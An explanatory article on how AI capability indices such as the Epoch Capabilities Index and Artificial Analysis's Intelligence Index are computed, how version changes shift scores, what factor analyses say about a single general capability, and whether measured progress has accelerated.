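Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a 100-point lead gives the higher-rated one a 64% chance. The ratings are the ones that best fit all the recorded comparisons. Beating a strong opponent therefore raises a rating more than beating a weak one, and two models' ratings can be compared even if the models never faced each other directly.

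Arena applies this method to its visitors' votes. Artificial Analysis uses pairwise comparisons in AA-Briefcase, in which agents work on long business projects. In each comparison, one AI judge, drawn from a panel of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compares two agents' work on the same task for the quality of the analysis and the presentation. Software also converts results on fixed pass-or-fail criteria into artificial matches. When Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase to its index in September, GPT-6 Astra was about 85 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. On the chess scale, that lead corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons.

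A single rating cannot represent circular results. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The best fit gives all three the same rating, which wrongly predicts 50% for every pair. Such circles can arise when judges value different things in different comparisons, such as style in one and accuracy in another.

Only differences between ratings have a meaning, so somebody has to fix the scale. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000 and converts AA-Briefcase ratings into a share of the available points:

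share = (rating − 500) / 2000, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

Claude Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase with a rating of 1812. Its share is 0.656, which earns 9.8 of the 15 index points available.

New comparisons can change every rating in the pool. To keep index scores stable, Artificial Analysis freezes the AA-Briefcase rating used in the index when it adds a model. The drawback is that two models in the same table may have ratings from different months and different sets of opponents. In September, the company switched to a version of Bradley-Terry that allows for differences in the judges' reliability. The ratings shifted, but the order of the models stayed largely the same.

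### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Benchmarks quickly stop being useful, so models from 2023 and 2026 have few tests in common. The ECI handles this with item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and tests' difficulty together from the scores. Examiners developed it to compare students who had taken different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, adapts the method to AI models and whole benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its researchers helped write it, but the index belongs to Epoch AI alone.

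Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, which is its ECI value, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is 0 and the expected score is 50%. As capability increases beyond that point, the expected score rises toward 100% in smaller and smaller steps.

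The slope determines how quickly the score rises around the midpoint. Solving the formula for C shows how:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

At an expected score of 80%, p/(1 − p) is 4, so the model is ln 4/α above the benchmark's difficulty. At 20%, the ratio is ¼ and the model is ln 4/α below it. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes

2 ln 4 / α ≈ 2.77 / α

WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so most of the rise in its scores takes about 35 ECI points. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same rise takes only 13. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well if they are close to its difficulty and poorly if they aren't, while WeirdML gives a coarser measurement over a wider range.

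The formula also counts gains differently from a weighted mean. If ARC-AGI were the only test, an improvement from 50% to 60% would raise a model's ECI by 1.9 points. An improvement from 90% to 95% would raise it by 3.6 points, although it is half as large in percentage points.

**Noise.** Real scores don't lie exactly on the curve. A model may be unusually good at one kind of task, or the tester may have used a poor setup. The ECI therefore treats each score as a random draw from a beta distribution, a family of bell-shaped or skewed curves that stay between 0 and 1. The distribution is centred on the expected score p and has a standard deviation of

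2σ√(p(1 − p))

where σ is the amount of noise in that benchmark at the midpoint. If σ is 0.10, scores vary by about 10 percentage points around an expected 50% and by 6 around an expected 90%.

When σ is 0.10, the variance 4σ²p(1 − p) equals p(1 − p)/25, the same as for an ordinary test of 25 independent questions. The formula doesn't include the number of questions in the benchmark. A test with thousands of questions can still have a large σ if its scores fit badly with those of other tests.

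Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, a rule that the noise formula helps explain. Near the ends of the curve, a small error in the score corresponds to a large error in estimated capability. By a linear approximation, a score of 99% gives a capability estimate about five times less precise than a score of 50%. A model that meets the rule keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones. Because the beta distribution excludes exactly 0 and 1, Epoch AI raises scores below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowers scores above 99.9% to 99.9%.

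Epoch AI estimates all these quantities with Bayesian statistics, which starts with a range of possible values (a prior) and uses the data to work out which are plausible. The priors for capability and difficulty are flat from −50 to 50 on an internal scale, so a new model from a leading company starts with the same prior as any other. The method doesn't use release dates, computing power or developers' names.

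Epoch AI estimates how much slopes and noise levels typically vary between benchmarks and uses this to keep the estimates for a benchmark with little data from becoming extreme. This helps if the benchmark resembles the others, but it understates how much an unusual benchmark differs from them.

**The scale.** The scores alone don't determine a scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling both while halving the slopes. Epoch AI first fixes the internal scale by making the difficulties add up to 0 and the slopes multiply to 1. It then converts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has an ECI of 150:

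ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

with the values of C taken from the internal scale. The numbers 130 and 150 have no meaning of their own, and an ECI of 150 doesn't make a model 15% more capable than an ECI of 130.

The fitting software normally draws 4,000 sets of values that are compatible with the data. Epoch AI publishes each model's average and a 90% interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. In its table of leading models, OpenAI's o1 has an ECI of 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released about three months later, has 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so there is some doubt about which model was more capable.

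Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale, not because Epoch AI knows their abilities perfectly. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. The intervals also take the recorded scores as given, so they don't account for selective reporting or contamination.

### What goes into the ECI

The current version covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' reports for 14. The last 14 are mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so selective reporting is likely to affect the scores of older, less capable models more than those of the newest ones. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick, and adds that results from its own runs and from independent leaderboards are published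 whatever the outcome.

Before fitting the curves, Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing and for known errors in the questions:

adjusted score = (score − guessing score) / (highest possible score − guessing score)

Epoch AI converts a score of 85% on GPQA Diamond to 80%, because guessing alone earns 25%. It divides scores on the old FrontierMath Tier 4 by 0.6, because it puts the error rate of that version at 40%. If a model has scores on both the old and the corrected version, Epoch AI uses only the corrected one.

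When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for instance at different effort levels or from different hosting companies, Epoch AI keeps the highest. This suits an index meant to measure the most a model can do. It also favours models tested more often, since the highest of several results is partly luck. If a model's only host is careless, there is no other result to replace a score that is too low.

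If every model had a score on every benchmark, there would be 15,576 scores. IRT can work with far fewer because it doesn't have to fill in the missing ones. For example, if two benchmarks have a slope of 0.10 and difficulties of 140 and 160, a model that scored 73% on only the easier one and a model that scored 27% on only the harder one both get a capability of 150. A plain average would put the first model far ahead.

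To place the two benchmarks 20 points apart, the method needs other models that were tested on both, or a chain of models and tests that connects them. The distance is uncertain when there are few connections. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software and added many private benchmarks. According to the third-party profile *Epoch AI*, the links between Anthropic's private and public data are so sparse that its ECI values aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

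The method also assumes that a missing score would have been about as good as the model's other scores predict. If a company withholds a result because it was worse than expected, the estimate is too high, and curve fitting cannot reveal the error. The method further assumes that a single capability underlies all the scores.

### Why old ECI values change

Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new results for one model can change another's value. Suppose that a model's only score on a hard benchmark is 50%, and that Epoch AI has estimated the benchmark's difficulty at 150. Several new models, whose other results indicate a capability of 150, then score 62% on it instead of the expected 50%. With a slope of 0.10, this implies that the benchmark's difficulty is about 145. Because the benchmark is easier than first estimated, the older model's 50% now indicates a lower capability.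 Its estimate would fall by 5 points if nothing else were known about the model, but other scores usually make the change much smaller.

New data can also change the scale. Suppose that GPT-5 is 2.0 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the internal scale and that a newer model is 1.0 above GPT-5. The newer model's ECI is 160. If further results widen the gap between Sonnet and GPT-5 to 2.5 units and the newer model stays 1.0 above GPT-5, its ECI falls to 158. GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, so the revision changes every score except those of the two anchors.

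These revisions generally improve the estimates because they use more data, but they cause errors when somebody subtracts a value in one edition from a value in another. The *Overview* describes an index of 41 benchmarks, and the current list has 59. A difference of one or two points between those editions could come entirely from the new benchmarks.

A change of scale can affect a model's score much more than new data does. In NCRI, another index that fits abilities to a table of models and questions, GPT-6 Astra's value was 195.5 in version 15.0 and 159.0 in version 15.2. NCRI's *Changelog* lists old and new values side by side to make the break visible, with a warning not to use them for conversion.

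### What a new version did to Claude Opus 5

Artificial Analysis revises its index by replacing tests and changing weights. Between January and November 2026, it used nine numbered versions, from 4.0 to 5.0.1, and four of them began in September. Some models have published scores on more than one:

| Model | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | |
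| Claude Fable 5, with a fallback model | 60 | 50 | |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | | 53 | 57 |

Claude Opus 5 topped the index with a score of 63 when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1.1 on August 6. In September, it scored 51 on version 4.3 at maximum effort. The August announcement doesn't name the effort level, so a difference in settings could account for part of the 12-point drop. But Claude Fable 5 fell by 10 points over nearly the same versions, with a fallback model both times, which suggests that most of Opus 5's drop came from changes to the index.

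The new tests were harder. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) had given 6% of the weight to GPQA Diamond, on which the best models scored close to the maximum. Version 4.2 removed it and gave 10% to GDP.pdf, in which models answer questions about long professional documents and get credit only if they meet every criterion. The best model scored 33.2%, which added 3.3 of a possible 10 points to its index score. Version 4.3 introduced a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, on which Opus 5 scored 49%.

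By the end of October, Artificial Analysis had either removed each of the ten components of the June index or replaced it with a new edition. The top score was 63 in August, 53 in early September and 58 in October. In November it was 65, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If these scores are read as one series, AI would appear to have got worse at the end of the summer and barely passed its August level by November.

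A new version of an index can also raise one model's score and lower another's. GPT-6 Astra gained 4 points between versions 4.3 and 5.0. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, scored at least 42 on version 4.3, because it ranked above a model with that score, but 32 on version 5.0. The gap between the two models grew from at most 11 points to 25, although neither model changed.

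Artificial Analysis reported that the best open-weight model trailed the overall leader by 12 points on version 5 of its Intelligence Index, compared with 3 on version 4.3. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, attributes the wider gap to the new index's private questions, which it argues remove points that open models had gained by optimizing for public ones.

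That explanation is only partly convincing. Private tests or answers account for 60% of version 5, up from 45%, but Artificial Analysis found the widest gaps on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is a private test. Both are new to the index, so developers had less time to prepare for them, but they may also require abilities that open models lack. The new selection of questions can also widen a gap. For CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 of 70 problems that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. If two models solve all 30 of those, an 11-point gap on the remaining 40 would be about 6 points on the full set.

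Artificial Analysis has good reasons to replace tests that have become too easy or whose answers may have leaked. The company says it held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches, and it retests models so that scores within a version are comparable. Minor updates usually change scores little. When version 4.1.1 replaced the AI models that grade answers, most scores moved by less than a point, although Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7.

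Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 for comparisons over longer periods. According to IT之家, it places major language models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale and draws on the ECI's method. If it estimates all models jointly, as the ECI does, it will avoid sudden drops like that of Claude Opus 5, but its older values will shift slightly whenever new results are added.

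## What a single capability number measures

Any set of test scores can be averaged or fitted to a curve, whether or not the result means anything. Capability is abstract, so whether an index measures it is a question of construct validity. Given a table of many models' scores on many benchmarks, researchers can examine this by estimating how many separate abilities are needed to explain the pattern of scores, and by checking how well a model's results on some benchmarks predict its score on another.

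### How factor analysis works

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability, g, contributed to all the scores. Later studies kept finding the same pattern. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the largest shared component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

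Factor analysis turns this idea into an equation. With one factor, an AI model's standardized score on benchmark i is

zᵢ = λᵢ × g + uᵢ

where g is the model's general ability, λᵢ (the loading) is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and uᵢ is everything that affects only that benchmark. If the equation holds and g has a variance of 1, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. If the correlation is 0.85 instead, they share something besides g, and the analysis may need a second factor. The variation that the factors explain is the common variance.

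Factor analysis doesn't show why scores rise together. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. A factor analysis would find one strong factor, even though the two don't measure a common ability. Newer AI models tend to be better at nearly everything, so differences in release date can likewise make their benchmark scores correlate.

### Two tests of one leaderboard

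In *One Capability or Many?*, Louis Zhu (2026) applied both methods to Artificial Analysis's leaderboard as of July 6, 2026. Four of the twelve benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or tasks that require software tools. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before analyzing whether these four measure anything that the other eight don't.

The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. Zhu kept the 421 with scores on enough benchmarks. The main results come from the 96 of those with scores on all twelve.

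Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The largest component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance, or 9.53 of 12 units, with each standardized benchmark contributing one unit. This is well above the share typical of people's test scores, but the comparison is not quite fair because the leaderboard mixes older and newer models and includes some models at several settings, which strengthens the correlations.

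To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu used parallel analysis, which compares each component's variance with results from random numbers in a table of the same size. The second component had a variance of 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57 that random data exceed only 5% of the time, so Zhu kept one factor. A single factor accounts for all the common variance by definition, so Zhu also extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was. It accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

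Release date explained about half of the variation in this factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then removed a straight-line time trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points, just short of the 15-point threshold. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. With one entry per model instead of one per setting, the drop was 24.1 points.

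The adjustment also removes real progress, because newer models are better. It leaves the differences between models of about the same age, which matter most to a buyer choosing among current ones.

The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Even after the date adjustment, parallel analysis supported only one factor. In the three-factor version, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, but so did Terminal-Bench Hard, a coding test, and AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalizes made-up answers. These two tests had higher loadings than two of the economic benchmarks, so "economic" would be a poor name for that factor.

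The prediction test, by contrast, favored three factors over a single average. Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time, predicted its scores from the other eleven, and checked the predictions on configurations not used to fit them. A plain average of the eleven explained 77.1% of the variation in the missing scores, and three factors explained 80.8%. Using three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), so the benchmarks contain some information that a single average loses.

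The gain was small and depended on the method. Zhu obtained it with linear methods, while decision-tree methods, which predicted less well overall, did better with the single average. Using three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by an average of 0.048, so the result doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure something special. A stricter test would have left out all four economic benchmarks at once, because the predictors for each included the other three.

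The two results are compatible because, with only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be large to pass parallel analysis, but a smaller one can still improve predictions. Zhu recommends that benchmark makers run both tests and state which one their benchmark passed.

The first factor alone explained only 11% of the variation in the missing scores, which seems to contradict the finding of a dominant factor. This is probably because the scoring formula removes much of what the three factors have in common, and that common part is the best predictor.

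### Why studies find one factor or eight

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a similar pattern in a broader set of 591 models on twelve tests. According to Zhu's summary, the average correlation was 0.73, and the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters. Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence" because researchers disagree about whether such results reflect intelligence or only achievement.

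*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examined the influence of size more closely, using the scores of 4,395 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from detecting sarcasm to evaluating logical formulas. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across tasks. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so size accounted for some of the agreement between tasks but not most of it.

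Kearns argues that standard factor analysis wrongly treats model size as a capability, and proposes a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. To test it, Kearns left out one task at a time, fitted the prediction to the lowest 80% of scores on that task and predicted the top 20%, which resembles forecasting the results of better AI models. Kearns's approach predicted these scores more accurately than one based on principal components, a method related to factor analysis that also captures variation specific to single tests.

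Other researchers have found more factors. Zhu reports that Burnell and colleagues found three in 29 models on 27 tasks, and that Maimon and colleagues found eight in 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests and models. A more varied set of tests can yield more factors, and a wider range of model sizes and ages strengthens the first factor.

The number of factors found also depends on the rule for keeping them. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps components with a variance above 1, along with a threshold for the total variance explained. Under Kaiser's rule, a component must explain more than 8.3% of the total variance in a table of 12 benchmarks, but only 2.3% in a table of 44. Random scores for 60 models on 44 benchmarks would usually produce more than a dozen components that pass Kaiser's rule.

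Different rules for choosing the number of factors can give different answers for the same table. For Zhu's 96 configurations, parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule gave one factor, while the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs better fit against added complexity, gave four. A claim that AI has one capability or eight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

### Equal scores, different abilities

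In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed individual answers as well as total scores from more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six possible structures of model ability by how well each predicted whether held-out answers were correct. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a structure gives a correct answer a higher probability of being right than an incorrect one. A single general factor had an AUC of 0.90. Their preferred structure, which adds a separate skill for each benchmark, had an AUC of 0.95.

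In that structure, each answer depends on both general ability and a skill specific to the benchmark, such as familiarity with its style of question. Hardy and colleagues point out that two models can then have equal scores on every benchmark and still differ in ability. Suppose that each of two benchmarks has 50 questions that depend mostly on general ability and 50 that depend mostly on its own specific skill:

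| | General questions right | Specific questions right | Score on each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60% |
| Model B | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 60% |

Models A and B each score 60% on both benchmarks. A weighted mean, an average rank and the ECI, which uses benchmark scores rather than individual answers, would all treat them as equal. But on a new benchmark made up only of general questions, A would score about 80% and B about 50%, a difference that could be predicted only from their individual answers.

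Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by estimated general ability. This ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard's, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. This is a good reason not to give much weight to first place. It doesn't prove that the other models were overrated, because general ability is itself an estimate and a user may value the specific skills that it leaves out.

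### One skill counted twice

Whichever structure Hardy and colleagues tried, some pairs of questions remained more closely related than it could explain. Such questions partly repeat each other, and whole benchmarks can do the same. Suppose that an index averages four tests, two of which measure the same coding skill:

| | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Law | Medicine | Mean of four tests | Mean of three skills |
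|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 65.0 | 60.0 |
| Model Q | 60 | 60 | 65 | 65 | 62.5 | 63.3 |

P leads because coding has half the weight. If the two coding tests count as one, Q leads. Doubling the weight of coding is reasonable for a software company, but it should be a deliberate choice rather than a side effect of how many coding tests exist.

Version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index gives 25% of its weight to two tests from the Terminal-Bench family. In Zhu's three-factor analysis, two earlier members of that family had loadings of 1.01 and 0.82 on the same factor. The current pair may overlap less, because one consists of scientific research tasks.

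Near-duplicates also make an index look more precise than it is. If n tests have errors with a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average error is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

The average error is 29% smaller with two tests than with one if the tests' errors are independent, but only 5% smaller if those errors have a correlation of 0.8. An index that treats every test as independent will therefore have uncertainty intervals that are too narrow.

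### What the component tests measure

Kearns argues that although a mathematics benchmark may have wrong answer keys or leaked questions, the combined results of many benchmarks that measure mathematical reasoning should give a better estimate than any one of them. Combining results reduces errors that differ from test to test. If nine tests have independent errors of 6 points each, the error of their average is 2 points. But if all nine scores are 6 points too high for the same reason, their average is also 6 points too high.

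The way a test is graded can be one such shared source of error. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, labeled each benchmark with the concept its makers said it measured, and compared how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models. The benchmarks had three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, and free answers graded by a language model. For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format predicted similar rankings more strongly (regression coefficient 0.275) than sharing a concept did (0.138). When Desai and colleagues grouped formats only by whether a language model graded the answers, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted greater similarity.

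Model rankings on "reasoning" benchmarks also matched rankings on "knowledge" benchmarks about as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. This means that an index can list many different abilities and still contain little separate information about each. Reasoning and knowledge may still be distinct abilities, because Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which could raise scores on both.

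A benchmark's label can also mislead readers about what its score measures. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a man and a woman going to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks.

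Even two tests of the same narrow subject can rank models differently. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney et al., 2026) presents a search tool that finds benchmark questions relevant to a particular use. On questions about Hinduism, some models at the top of a multiple-choice test ranked nearly last on a test of choosing how a text continues. The tool also found far fewer questions about programming in Go than in Python, so a high "programming" score may be weak evidence of skill in Go.

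Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks to see how well their makers had justified them. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and used keywords to narrow these to 2,189. A language model reduced the number to 522, and 29 experts selected the final 445 and answered a standard set of questions about each. They found that

- 78.2% of the papers defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested concepts, such as harmlessness.
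- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or gave estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.
- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

These percentages are approximate because coding the papers required judgment. For the 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covered only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many of the newer and company-made tests in current indices.

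The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), made one of the paper's findings sound worse than it was. It reported that around half of the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract ideas without clearly defining them. In the paper, 21.8% of the benchmarks gave no definition. The figure near one half is the share of definitions that concerned contested concepts, which a benchmark can still define clearly.

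The review gives anyone building an index a reason to check each component before assigning it a weight. If a test's makers never established what it measures, averaging it with other tests doesn't establish it either. But a benchmark can be useful without satisfying every recommendation. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, despite probable contamination, and asked for more clarity only where people use it as evidence of general logical reasoning.

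### Results outside the tests

Agreement among benchmarks can't establish that any of them predicts useful work. Zhu acknowledges that both tests in his study stay within a single leaderboard. The study's closest thing to outside evidence is GDPval, which rates models' work on professional tasks through pairwise comparisons. Zhu also cites Wan and colleagues' study of ten models, in which benchmarks designed around particular occupations predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did in most comparisons. This suggests that tests predict work better when they resemble it, although GDPval is itself a benchmark.

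Software offers a more direct check, because the people who maintain a project can judge whether they would accept a model's code. They need code that passes the tests, is readable and fits the rest of the project. Suppose an older model passes the tests on 50% of tasks and maintainers would accept 60% of those solutions, or 30% of all tasks. A newer model passes on 75%, but maintainers would accept only 48% of its passing solutions, or 36% of all tasks. The benchmark score rises by 25 points, while the share of usable solutions rises by 6. Applying the older model's 60% acceptance rate to the newer model would have predicted a rise of 15 points. One comparison with maintainers' decisions is not enough to estimate useful work from later scores, because the acceptance rate can change from model to model.

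### Why rankings hold up better than scores

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the study that applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway.

One possible reason is that researchers mostly need to know which of two methods is better, and a ranking can be correct even when the scores are wrong, as with the faulty version of FrontierMath. The strong general factor also helps, because if most tests put models in roughly the same order, replacing a few will rarely reverse a large lead.

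The same regularity supports Epoch AI's decision to place all models on one scale, which assumes that different tests measure something similar. Zhu found that a plain average explained 77% of the variation on a missing benchmark, which suggests that this assumption is a reasonable approximation, at least for recent models. A single scale is less suitable for choosing between two models with nearly equal scores or for predicting performance on a specialized task.

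A reliable ranking also doesn't guarantee a reliable rate of change. In separate work, Zhu used benchmark scores to build a quality-adjusted price index for AI services. Removing the benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of models (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the index's trend by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6 per year.

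## From an index to a claim about the pace of progress

To tell which of two models is better, a reader needs only the order of their scores. But a claim that progress has sped up compares the sizes of gains, so it makes sense only if equal distances on the scale represent equal gains. Statisticians call such a scale an interval scale. Degrees Celsius are an example, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30.

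Suppose a company releases one model a year and tests each one on the same questions. The table shows each result in three forms: the percentage of right answers, the odds (right answers per wrong answer), and the natural logarithm of the odds, the form used in item response theory.

| Year | Right answers | Log-odds | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 73% | 1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 88% | 2 | 7.4 |
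| 4 | 95% | 3 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 98% | 4 | 54.6 |

Progress is slowing when measured in percentages, with yearly gains that shrink from 23 points to 3. It is steady in log-odds and exponential in odds, where each value is 2.7 times the one before. The models rank in the same order in all three columns, and their answers are not enough to determine which column measures capability.

The general rule follows from calculus. If x is a model's value on one scale and y = f(x) is its value on another that keeps the same order, then

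d²y/dt² = f′(x) × d²x/dt² + f″(x) × (dx/dt)²

When progress on the first scale is steady, d²x/dt² is 0 and the first term disappears. Progress on the second scale then speeds up if f curves upward and slows down if f curves downward. Only a straight-line conversion, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves comparisons of pace unchanged. Changing the two models that Epoch AI uses to anchor the ECI scale would be a straight-line conversion, so the choice of anchors doesn't affect these comparisons.

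### The acceleration of April 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. For this analysis, Epoch AI refitted the index to 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It accepted models from before 2023 with only three benchmark scores, because few models from that time have more. It then kept only the 17 models that had the highest ECI when they were released.

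Through these points Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a date t*:

ECI = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t*)

The slope is b before the break and b + c after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates and chose the one with the smallest squared errors, April 8, 2024. The slope was 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using measures that penalize extra parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) favored two lines by a factor of 13.5, and the stricter Bayesian information criterion (BIC) by 5.7. When Epoch AI drew 2,000 random samples from the 17 points, two lines scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC. These comparisons probably overstate the evidence somewhat, because they treat the points as independent even though an unusually strong record-setting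 model delays the next record.

The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its direction. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and its interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Only six of the 17 data points come before the estimated break, and they rise unevenly. The record went up by 15 points between December 2021 and March 2022, by 7 in the following year, and by less than 1 in the year after that.

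A different starting point would therefore give a very different ratio. The record rose by only 1.5 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. Using those two models to measure the old pace would suggest that progress had become more than ten times faster. Epoch AI says that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions. That seems right for the conclusion that there was a break, but the 90% figure depends on the older models, whose ECI values are among the least certain in the data.

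### Why progress might have sped up

Epoch AI connects the acceleration with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. The dates don't fit perfectly. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, after Epoch AI's interval for the break. The LessWrong forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises a similar objection about another measure. On that measure, a faster trend began around February or March 2024 and included several models without built-in reasoning.

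The method may explain the early date. OpenAI's o1 scored about six points more than o1-mini, released only three months earlier. If progress did jump in late 2024, the bend would have to come before the jump, because the method fits two lines that must meet.

A later report, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allows for such a jump. It compares eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. This is a harder test than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve that follows past noise usually predicts badly.

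Epoch AI applied the test to four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a measure based on how long tasks take people
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine learning tasks

On the first three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data support faster progress but don't establish its exact form. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had already cautioned that real accelerations might be more gradual than a single break.

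On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that this benchmark, which allows five attempts and no outside tools, differs from the tasks that companies have recently trained on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change.

The other three measures lean toward programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI acknowledges that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. The mathematics index also reuses benchmarks from the ECI, so the three measures give less support than three independent ones would.

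The ratio of two to three also compares two kinds of model, whereas the 90% compares two periods. Once reasoning models took the lead, developers had less reason to work as hard on other models, which could have slowed progress in the comparison group.

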